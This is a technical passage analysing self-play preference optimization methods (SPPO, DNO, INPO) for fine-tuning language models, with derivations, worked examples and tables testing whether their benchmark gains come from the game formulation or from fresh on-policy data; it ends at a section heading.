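# Self-play preference optimization: do its gains come from the game formulation or from online data?

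## The methods, the claim and the rival explanations

Self-play preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models on judgements that one answer is better than another. The methods treat those judgements as payoffs in a two-player game and train a model against itself. Researchers developed them from late 2023 onward because the usual approach gives every answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. On popular chatbot benchmarks, the game-based methods have beaten methods without a game by roughly two to fourteen points. But they also keep generating fresh training data from the model as it changes, and they tend to differ from their rivals in other ways, so their higher scores are weak evidence that the game caused the improvement.

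### Learning from comparisons

The methods train a language model on preference data. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that won a comparison and a response $y_l$ that lost it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this format. Either a person or another model may compare the responses, and a model that does so during training is called an annotator. The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and is a probability distribution over responses to the prompt.

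Most methods turn comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption that dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

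Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this assumption to work. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect people's choices, and fit a scalar reward model, a network that outputs one number per response. Last, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

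$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from the first step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the policy tends to drift towards responses where the reward model is unreliable.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales. Rafailov and colleagues solved that relation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences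 between scores, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the log-ratio just given, multiplied by $\beta$. Minimizing this loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, with the largest effect on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. There is no separate reward model, but the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, because each log-ratio acts as a score.

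The loss does not determine where the preference pairs come from. Offline DPO takes them from a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy as it changes. Fully online training samples responses from the latest policy, labels them, updates the policy immediately and discards the data. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call the approach between these two "batched on-policy": each round samples a dataset-sized batch from the current policy, trains on it for a while, and starts the next round from the resulting policy. Iterative DPO and most game-based methods for language models work this way. For example, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, ran three rounds on about 20,000 prompts each, sampled five new responses per prompt, and kept the best and worst as a training pair.

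### Cycles and the preference game

A group can have intransitive preferences even when none of its members does. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with an example of the following form. If three people rank three responses, the first as C > A > B, the second as B > C > A, and the third as A > B > C, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

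No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, because A would have to outscore B, B outscore C, and C outscore A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model for these three people gives every response the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, when the true odds are two to one. The policy that maximizes such scores can also change completely after a small change in the mix of raters. In another example from Munos and colleagues, that policy always gives one response when one type of rater is slightly rarer than the other two, and always gives a different response when that type is slightly more common.

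That is the original motive for the game. In place of a scalar reward model, the game-based methods start from a preference model, which takes two responses together and returns the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that the first one wins. It need not be transitive. Two players each pick a policy, and each receives the probability that its response beats the other's. The target is the policy that does best against its worst opponent,

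$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is the Nash policy, also called the von Neumann winner or minimax winner. No other policy beats it more than half the time. In the three-person example, it answers A, B and C a third of the time each, so every opponent wins exactly half its comparisons. A policy that always answers A would lose two times in three to one that always answers C.

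Maximizing the win rate against a fixed opponent would not give the same guarantee. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that a third policy might still beat the resulting policy.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) stress that when some reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximizes that reward. Without penalties or restrictions on the policy, the game formulation can therefore help only when no reward function explains the preferences, and the standard example of this is cyclic preferences.

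### The methods, the benchmarks and the claim

Five methods account for most of the discussion:

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy.
- SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, rewards each sample with the share of the policy's other samples that it beats. Its authors tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models.
- SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, shares its full name with SPO but is independent work. It uses a squared loss to tie the change in each response's probability to that response's estimated win rate.
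- DNO, from Rosset and colleagues, has a theoretical version that learns from differences in win rate, and a practical version that uses the DPO loss on pairs which may include responses by GPT-4.
- INPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, needs only a winner and a loser for each pair, and its squared loss keeps the policy near both its previous version and the original reference.

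Newer variants keep appearing, still motivated by intransitive preferences. *S-SPPO* (2026) presents SPPO as a basic answer to such preferences and notes that it trains on on-policy data with a lightweight preference model. The on-policy data and the preference model are two of the rival explanations for SPPO's gains.

Most of the scores come from three benchmarks, all graded by a language model. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own, and the score is the percentage of wins. Because longer answers tend to win, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard works similarly, with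 an older GPT-4 as the opponent and 500 harder, mostly technical prompts taken from crowdsourced data. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that it agrees with Chatbot Arena's rankings 98.6% of the time. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer.

A Nash policy's guarantee covers every possible opponent, and none of these scores measures that. Two of them record how often a model beats a single fixed opponent, and the third is an absolute grade. A policy could do very well against GPT-4 Turbo and still lose to another policy.

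The reported gains are large. Wu and colleagues used SPPO to raise Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 28.5%, compared with 26.4% for the best iterative DPO model they tested. Rosset and colleagues used DNO to raise a model of similar size from 7% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues reported the widest gap over iterative DPO, with 42.6% for INPO against 28.5% for iterative DPO using the same starting model and preference model. They took the results as support for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption.

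### What else could explain the gains

A game-based run usually differs from its baseline in more than one way. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the practical version of DNO and listed its components: batches of on-policy samples, a teacher's response among the candidates, ratings by a language model against a rubric, a minimum margin between winner and loser, and some reuse of pairs from earlier rounds. Any of these could raise a score without the game formulation.

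Munos and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty. Their summarization experiments compared Nash-MD with an RLHF baseline, but Nash-MD learned from a preference model and the baseline from a reward model, and they did not claim that either approach was superior. Plain self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with the baseline, roughly a tie, and the best Nash-MD variant won 59.8%. Wu and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison. Their own iterative DPO run used the same starting model, prompts, preference model and pair selection as SPPO, so the main differences were the loss and its separately tuned settings.

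The table lists the explanations that do not depend on the game's logic, and the kind of result that would support each.

| Possible source of the gain | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the current policy | DPO without a game recovers most of the gain once it trains on fresh samples, and a game-based loss achieves little on a fixed dataset |
| The form of the loss | The gap remains when both methods use the same samples, labels and tuning effort, and changes when only the loss changes |
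| The reference policy | DPO improves just as much when it adopts the same fixed or regularly reset reference |
| The preference model or annotator | Iterative DPO catches up when it takes labels from the same model, and a weaker annotator hurts both methods |
| Teacher responses | Most of the gain disappears when the pairs contain only the policy's own responses |
| The choice of pairs | Scores move with the margin or the selection rule while the loss stays the same |
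| Response length and the judge | The gap narrows between answers of equal length, or under a judge unrelated to the annotator |
| Tuning and chance | A wider search over settings lifts the baseline, or repeat runs of one method differ by as much as the two methods do |

Some of these explanations are hard to separate. A preference model may simply be a more accurate annotator than a reward model. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley–Terry reward models and note that preference models do clearly better. That advantage need not have anything to do with cyclic preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that scalar models can misrank even transitive preferences when their assumptions fail. Iterative DPO can also use a preference model for its labels, so better labels are not unique to the game formulation. Sampling and optimization are also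 hard to separate. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) treats online learning of a Nash policy as one joint problem, since a policy that rarely samples good responses has little chance to learn from them, whatever loss it uses.

The game formulation itself could also produce a gain, in two different ways. The first, which motivated the formulation, is by handling cyclic preferences. If this explains the gain, the annotator's labels must contain cycles among responses that the policy actually produces, and the advantage over reward-based methods should grow where cycles are more common.

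The other sense doesn't require cycles. Once a response wins nearly every comparison, raising its score further barely changes the win rate but still raises the average score. Munos and colleagues give a small example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). An unconstrained policy maximizes both its average score and its win rate by always giving the second response. But if the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, a crude stand-in for the effect of a KL penalty, it gets the highest average score, about 0.73, by giving the first two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third response averages only 0.69 but beats that mixture in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

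The margin is tiny, and the example isn't evidence that the effect is large in a real language model. It does show that maximizing a reward and maximizing a win rate can lead to different policies under a constraint, even when preferences are perfectly transitive, and practical training always constrains the policy somehow. If the gains come from this difference in objective, different losses that target the same win rate should do about equally well, and all of them should beat a method that maximizes the average score.

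An experiment in which a scalar reward model supplies all the labels would separate the two senses fairly cleanly, because those labels cannot contain a cycle. If the advantage over iterative DPO disappears, cycles remain a possible cause, as does anything else the preference model contributed. If the advantage survives, cycles cannot have produced it, but the win-rate objective, the loss and the tuning all still could have.

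## What the self-play update computes and how it differs from iterative DPO

One round of self-play starts from the current policy $\pi_t$, and everything in it depends on a single quantity, the rate at which a response would beat a fresh response from that same policy:

$$p_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

(The formulas in this section leave out the prompt, since the methods treat each prompt separately.) SPPO, DNO and INPO all build on the multiplicative-weights update, a standard procedure for solving repeated games. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's win rate, then rescales:

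$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, p_t(y)\big)}{Z_t}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $Z_t$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The formula has the same shape as the exact solution behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Use the win rate $p_t$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $1/\eta$ as $\beta$, and the two are identical. So the updated policy is the one that maximizes

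$$P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

A single round is therefore ordinary RLHF with an unusual reward. The game formulation matters only across rounds, because the reward changes whenever the policy does.

Rosset and colleagues use this to show that the new policy beats the old one at least half the time. The old policy scores exactly one half on the objective above, because it ties with itself and its KL penalty is zero. The new policy scores at least as much, so its win rate against the old one must be at least $1/2 + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \| \pi_t)/\eta$.

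Nobody can compute this update exactly for a language model, because the win rate is an average over all possible opposing responses and $Z_t$ is a sum over all possible responses. The methods differ mainly in how they handle these two quantities.

### Three ways to fit the update

SPPO takes the logarithm of both sides and fits the result by least squares. In the exact update, the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$ equals $\eta\,p_t(y) - \log Z_t$. Wu and colleagues estimate the win rate from five samples per prompt, replace $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$, and minimize

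$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat p_t(y) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

The update should raise a response's probability if it beats the policy's own responses more than half the time, lower it if it wins less than half the time, and leave it unchanged if it wins exactly half.

The constant is a rough approximation. Wu and colleagues derive it by assuming that every preference between two responses is an independent coin toss and that the number of samples goes to infinity. If the responses instead have a strict order, the right constant is $\log\frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta}$, which for large $\eta$ is close to $\eta$, about twice the coin-toss value. They chose the coin-toss value partly to allow for intransitive preferences. They also argue that the constant need not be exact, since it works like the baseline in a policy-gradient method, which reduces the noise in the updates.

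The SPPO runs used $\eta = 1000$, so a response with a win rate of 0.7 has a target log-ratio of 200. Its probability would have to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, which is impossible for any response that starts out more likely than $e^{-200}$. One pass over about 20,000 prompts at a small learning rate is unlikely to get near such targets. In practice, the loss raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response with a strength roughly proportional to $\hat p_t(y) - \tfrac12$. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO, with its batched sampling, as a "semi-online" policy-gradient method whose reward is the win rate.

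DNO cancels $Z_t$ by comparing two responses, as DPO does. In its theoretical version, the loss is a cross-entropy between two probabilities. The target is $\sigma\big(p_t(y_1) - p_t(y_2)\big)$, and the policy's prediction is

$$\sigma\left(\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right).$$

Since win rates are between 0 and 1, the target is always between about 0.27 and 0.73, so even a response that always wins gets only a moderate update. The pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model, because $p_t$ already accounts for the opponent. The sampler affects how much data the method needs, but in theory it doesn't change the policy the method is designed to find.

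INPO also works with pairs, and changes two things. The first is a pull towards the original reference policy. Zhang and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ to the game, and the exact update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,p_t(y)\big).$$

Each round thus starts from a blend of the reference and the current policy. (Nash-MD also starts from such a blend, but it measures win rates against the blend as well. INPO measures them against the current policy, which is much easier to sample from.)

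The second change removes the win rates from the loss. Let $h(y,y')$ be the difference between $y$ and $y'$ in log-probability under the new policy, minus the same difference under the blend. In the exact update, $h(y,y')$ equals $\eta\big(p_t(y) - p_t(y')\big)$. Zhang and colleagues instead ask an annotator which response is better and minimize

$$\Big(h(y_w, y_l) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Although the target is the same for every pair, the loss still captures win rates on average if both responses are drawn independently from $\pi_t$. A response with a win rate of 0.58 is then the winner in 58% of its pairs and the loser in 42%, so the upward pushes outnumber the downward ones by 16 percentage points, which is exactly $2(p_t(y) - \tfrac12)$. Averaged over many pairs, the constant-target loss differs from the loss with the true win rates only by a term that doesn't depend on the policy,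 so the same policy minimizes both.

The table sets the methods beside iterative DPO. It uses one convention for $\eta$ throughout, although the original papers differ.

| Method | Source of the responses | Reference | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Best and worst of 5 from $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | $\eta(\hat p_t - \tfrac12)$ for each response | Squared, one term per response |
| DNO, theoretical | Any sampler, with win rates measured against $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | $\sigma$ of the difference in win rates | Logistic, on the pair |
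| DNO, practical | $\pi_t$, GPT-4 and some older pairs | $\pi_t$ | The better response wins | Logistic, on the pair |
| INPO | Two draws from $\pi_t$ in theory, best and worst of 8 in the runs | Blend of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\eta/2$ for every pair | Squared, on the pair |
| Iterative DPO | $\pi_t$, often best and worst of several | $\pi_t$ or a fixed $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | The better response wins | Logistic, on the pair |

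### The practical version of DNO is iterative DPO

The rows for practical DNO and iterative DPO have the same target and the same loss. Rosset and colleagues dropped the soft target because they could not measure win rates precisely enough to use it. Instead, they treated the better response as a certain winner, which would require an infinite difference in win rates in the theoretical loss. They point out that multiplying the win rates and the coefficient on the policy's log-ratios by the same constant doesn't change the ideal update, and a large constant pushes the soft target towards 0 or 1. But a large constant also makes learning less efficient. As a compromise, they discarded pairs with small margins and used hard labels for the rest. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference.

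Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO's practical algorithm can be described as an iterative version of DPO. Wu and colleagues call it "essentially the same as iterative DPO", and Zhang and colleagues call it an online version of DPO. Rosset and colleagues say that their general framework is broader and also covers games with a KL penalty. They add that the KL term is justified differently in each method, by the theory of repeated games in DNO and by the need to control a reward-maximizing policy in DPO. That may be so, but the gradient on a given pair is the same in both methods.

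The annotation in the DNO experiments moves practical DNO even further from the game. GPT-4 saw all the candidate responses together and rated each on a six-point scale. Scalar ratings like these cannot produce a preference cycle among the candidates. DNO's gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 are evidence that a well-designed iterative DPO works, but they provide very little evidence about whether the game formulation helps.

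### A cycle, worked through

SPPO and INPO use their own losses, so the question for them is whether their updates differ substantively from DPO's on the same fresh data. A cycle in the preferences is the obvious case to check.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The current policy gives A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Identical responses tie. Then

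$$\begin{aligned}
p_t(A) &= 0.6(0.5) + 0.2(0.7) + 0.2(0.3) = 0.50,\\
p_t(B) &= 0.6(0.3) + 0.2(0.5) + 0.2(0.7) = 0.42,\\
p_t(C) &= 0.6(0.7) + 0.2(0.3) + 0.2(0.5) = 0.58.
\end{aligned}$$

C does best because it beats A, the response the policy usually generates. With $\eta = 1$, the self-play update moves the policy from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to about (0.599, 0.184, 0.216).

On the same problem, DPO draws pairs from the policy, labels each by the probabilities above, and fits Bradley–Terry scores. No scores can reproduce the cycle, but the best fit is about 0 for A, −0.33 for B and +0.33 for C. These scores put C first and B last, as the win rates do. With $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\beta = 4$, the exact DPO solution is about (0.599, 0.184, 0.217), which agrees with the self-play update to within a thousandth.

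This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. When the pairs come from $\pi_t$, the best-fitting scores $s$ satisfy

$$\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = p_t(y)$$

for every response $y$, because that is what setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero requires. The fitted model gets individual comparisons wrong (here it prefers C to B, when B actually beats C), but it reproduces every response's win rate against the current policy exactly. And since the left-hand side rises with $s(y)$, a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher score. DPO on fresh pairs therefore ranks the responses in the same order as self-play does, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

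The ranking also changes as the policy does. If the policy later becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so that it usually answers C, the win rates against it are 0.42 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.50 for C, and a new Bradley–Terry fit gives B the top score. Iterative DPO can track these changes because it fits new scores each round, which a fixed set of scores could not do. If the reference is also reset every round, iterative DPO leaves the policy unchanged only when every response has a 0.50 win rate against the policy, and the same is true of the self-play update. In this example, that happens at the Nash policy, which gives each response a third of the time.

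The two updates still differ in how strongly they favor responses that win by a wide margin. When win rates are close to one half, Bradley–Terry scores are roughly four times the win rate's distance from one half, which is why $\beta = 4$ matched $\eta = 1$. But if a policy nearly always gives one response and a rival response beats it 99% of the time, the rival's lead in win rate is 0.49, or 1.96 after multiplying by four, while its lead in score is 4.6. DPO therefore shifts the policy much more strongly towards near-certain winners than a game-based update tuned to match it near one half. This is again the difference between maximizing a score and maximizing a win rate, and it does not depend on preferences being cyclic.

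### When fresh pairs stop standing in for the opponent

If a pairwise preference model labels fresh samples from the policy, the data already include the opponent's responses, so a method doesn't need a game-based loss to respond to the opponent. This argument depends on conditions that real training runs often don't meet.

For the opponent to affect which response ranks first, the labels must come from pairwise judgements. If a scalar reward model supplies them through the Bradley–Terry formula, the fit recovers the reward model's scores regardless of which policy produced the pairs, so the ranking of responses stays the same from round to round. Fresh samples may still help in other ways.

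The pairs must also come from the current policy. Suppose the policy has moved to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) but the training pairs still come from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). DPO still favours C, although B is now the response that beats the policy. An offline dataset has this problem throughout training. Practical DNO has it to a lesser degree, because each new training set includes up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and a shrinking share of older ones.

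Using some old data isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A method can deliberately train against past versions of the policy. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this by averaging win rates over several opponents. Reusing old pairs is a rough version of the same idea, except that nobody has chosen the mix of opponents on game-theoretic grounds.

The third condition is that both responses are independent draws from the policy. SPPO, INPO and most iterative DPO runs violate it because they sample several responses and keep only the best and the worst. The effect depends on how a method picks them. Wu and colleagues give each of the five responses its average score against all five. If the five samples in the example are three As, one B and one C, then C has the best average and B the worst. C becomes the winner and B the loser, even though the annotator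 would prefer B to C in a direct comparison. Favoring C over B matches the direction of the self-play update, and their iterative DPO baseline does the same because it uses the same selection rule. But the fit no longer reproduces the win rates, since the pair leaves out A, the policy's usual answer.

SPPO's loss is less affected by this kind of selection than a pairwise loss is. Each response has its own target, which Wu and colleagues estimate from all five samples, so training on only two of them doesn't distort it. They also tried a shortcut that estimates the win rates from the chosen winner and loser alone. In the example, the shortcut would give C an estimated win rate of 0.4 instead of 0.58 and lower its probability when it should rise. Yet the shortcut barely changed the final length-controlled scores, which suggests that such reversals were rare in their data or did little harm.

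INPO's runs used a knockout tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. The tournament compares eight responses in pairs, then compares winners with winners and losers with losers, until eleven comparisons have identified one best and one worst response. If the strongest responses beat each other in a cycle, the bracket determines which one wins. Zhang and colleagues also discard any pair in which the overall loser beats the overall winner, so they would usually discard the C-over-B pair above. The equivalence between INPO's constant target and the true win rates requires independent draws, so it doesn't strictly hold for the runs that produced INPO's scores.

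### Online IPO and the Nash policy

A theorem about Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a loss that wasn't designed for games, makes the link between fresh data and the game exact. IPO uses DPO's log-ratios but replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. It trains the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios, always taken relative to the original reference policy, towards a fixed value, $1/(2\tau)$. On an offline dataset, it finds the policy that does best, after a KL penalty, against whatever policy produced the data.

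Zhang and colleagues credit Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), with a proof that the online version of this objective has the Nash policy of the KL-penalized game as its minimizer. One can see why from INPO's update. Set $\eta\tau = 1$, so that the pull to the reference is at full strength. The current policy drops out of the blend, INPO's loss turns into the IPO loss, and its minimizer is

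$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(p_t(y)/\tau\big).$$

This is the best reply to $\pi_t$ under the penalty. If the pairs come from $\pi$ itself, $p_t$ becomes the win rate against $\pi$. A policy that satisfies the equation is then its own best reply, which makes it a Nash policy.

The offline and online versions use the same loss and differ only in where the pairs come from. That difference is enough to turn a method with a fixed opponent into one that solves the game. The same reasoning holds approximately for DPO, with Bradley–Terry scores in place of win rates.

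The theorem identifies the objective's minimum but not how to reach it. Calandriello and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, and Zhang and colleagues remark that it remains unclear whether this minimizes the objective effectively. Repeatedly moving to the best reply is risky because the next policy can be far from the last one. Zhang and colleagues note that such greedy play can fail badly in the worst case, which is why INPO also keeps each policy close to its predecessor. The same choice arises in iterative DPO. Resetting the reference each round makes each update a step from the current policy, while keeping the reference fixed makes each update closer to a new best reply.

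Solving for the Nash policy doesn't determine benchmark scores either. Wu and colleagues say that SPPO and IPO can both find it by design, but in their runs IPO scored several points below SPPO and also below their iterative DPO.

### What the guarantees cover

The convergence proofs in the game-based papers do not cover the released models. Wu and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the best possible opponent's advantage over the average of all the policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a learning rate that also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and it assumes that every round finds the exact minimum of a loss with the true $Z_t$. Their runs lasted three rounds with $\eta = 1000$ and a constant in place of $\log Z_t$, and the reported model is the last policy. To use the average, a developer would have to keep every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt.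 Rosset and colleagues, whose theorem also concerns the average, call this unrealistic and keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

The averaging matters because a policy can beat its predecessor while moving further from the Nash policy. In the example above, the updated policy beats the old one 50.3% of the time, consistent with the improvement guarantee, but the product of the three probabilities, which is largest at the Nash policy, falls from 0.0240 to 0.0239. With exact updates at a constant learning rate, this happens every round, so the policy spirals outwards, from mostly A to mostly C to mostly B and back. Beating the previous version is therefore a weak form of progress when preferences are cyclic, since a policy can do it forever while repeating the same cycle.

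INPO's pull towards the reference damps the spiral, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy itself converges to the Nash policy of the penalized game. Their theorem also assumes exact updates, with a learning rate that falls over time. After three updates, the bound on the KL divergence from the Nash policy is at least $6.4B^2$, where $B$ is the largest log-ratio between the run's policies and the reference. Even if $B = 1$, the bound allows a divergence of 6.4, which would put the final policy far from the Nash policy. The theorem is a good reason to expect INPO to be stable over many rounds, but not to conclude that a three-round run came close to equilibrium.

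### Two claims that the methods are the same

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, argues that many preference losses are equivalent. The paper introduces Opal, an algorithm that tries to reduce a preference objective to a standard form. Opal breaks the objective into three operations: adding a term to the score the policy implicitly gives each response, reweighting the margin between the winner's and loser's scores, and applying a final function such as the logistic loss. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to a standard form, and ten, including SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO and DNO, share DPO's. Gaikwad concludes that switching from DPO to SPPO doesn't change what the training optimizes.

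The claim is right for practical DNO, but it doesn't hold for SPPO. Write $a$ for the winner's log-ratio divided by $\eta$, and $b$ for the loser's. Wu and colleagues give the SPPO loss for a single pair with a certain winner as $(a - \tfrac12)^2 + (b + \tfrac12)^2$. A little algebra turns this into

$$\tfrac12\Big[(a - b - 1)^2 + (a + b)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the IPO loss, which depends only on the margin $a - b$. The second depends on the sum $a + b$, and no function of the margin can express it. For instance, $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.5$ and $a = -1$, $b = -2$ both have a margin of 1. DPO gives both pairs the same loss, as does IPO. SPPO gives the first pair a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 4.5, because in the second case the policy has made the winning response less likely than before. In a worked example, Gaikwad finds that the margins of DPO and SPPO are equal, but does not consider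 the second term.

Wu and colleagues consider this term particularly important, citing work by Pal and colleagues showing that DPO can widen the gap between two responses mostly by lowering the loser's probability, while the winner's hardly changes. The extra term is a plausible source of a gain, but one could add it to IPO without the game formulation. It appears in SPPO because SPPO replaces $\log Z_t$ with a constant instead of cancelling it, as pairwise methods do.

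Opal also seems to classify IPO and INPO inconsistently. It puts IPO in a separate class from DPO, although the two have the same margin and differ in the final function. It puts INPO in DPO's class, although INPO uses a squared loss, as IPO does, and its margin includes a second reference policy. Classifying by the final function would separate INPO from DPO, while classifying by the scores alone would put IPO in DPO's class.

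A bigger limitation for explaining the gains is that Opal compares losses on a given pair without considering where the pair came from. It therefore treats offline DPO, iterative DPO and DNO alike, although they differ in the source of their pairs, which is how the opponent enters training. Gaikwad also acknowledges that objectives in the same class can have different gradients and produce different trained models.

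*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of unification, based on adversarial imitation learning. This is also a two-player game, but its players are a policy trained to imitate an expert and a reward function trained to distinguish the two. In the basic version, the expert's responses come from a fixed dataset. To cover SPPO, the paper instead uses the policy's own samples, counting each response towards a positive group with weight $p_t(y)$ and a negative group with weight $1 - p_t(y)$. The reward function is the policy's own scaled log-ratio, $r$, which should be high on the positive group and low on the negative one, with a penalty on its square.

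The difference between the groups is the average of $(2p_t(y) - 1)\,r(y)$. Maximizing this difference minus the average of $r(y)^2$ is the same as minimizing the average of $\big(r(y) - (p_t(y) - \tfrac12)\big)^2$, which is SPPO's loss. INPO fits the same scheme with pairs of responses. In Li and colleagues' classification, SPPO and INPO minimize a form of $\chi^2$ divergence, while iterative DPO minimizes a KL divergence.

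None of those steps uses the fact that $p_t$ is a win rate. Any weight between 0 and 1 would work, including one from a scalar reward model, so the account can't show that the preference game contributes anything. It does describe how the losses differ. A $\chi^2$ penalty keeps the implicit reward within fixed limits, whereas a logistic loss lets it grow. The worked example showed the same contrast between win rates, which can't exceed 1, and scores, which have no upper limit. On this view, a gap between SPPO and iterative DPO on identical data would come from the form of the loss.

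Li and colleagues also infer that self-play has a capability ceiling, since an imitator can't surpass what it imitates. This is convincing when the target is a fixed set of demonstrations. In SPPO or INPO, however, the positive group changes every round, so the limit would have to come from what the annotator can distinguish, which the paper doesn't analyse. Its experiments cover only methods that learn from demonstrations, so they don't test this case or show whether a $\chi^2$ loss does better than a logistic one when both train on the same preference labels.

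## What sampling from the current model contributes without a game

Practical DNO is iterative DPO, and fresh pairs already include the opponent's responses in DPO's training data, so a game-based method's score means little without knowing what fresh data achieve alone. Researchers began measuring this in early 2024, as the first game-based methods were appearing. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Guo and colleagues had a language model choose between two responses the policy had just produced, then trained the policy on the preferred and rejected responses. Tsai and colleagues group this method with iterative DPO.

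Switching to online data usually makes two changes at once. The policy generates the training responses, instead of other models or people, and developers regenerate them as the policy changes. Some experiments measure the effect of the first change and others the effect of the second, and the two effects are quite different in size.

### A comparison at equal KL distance

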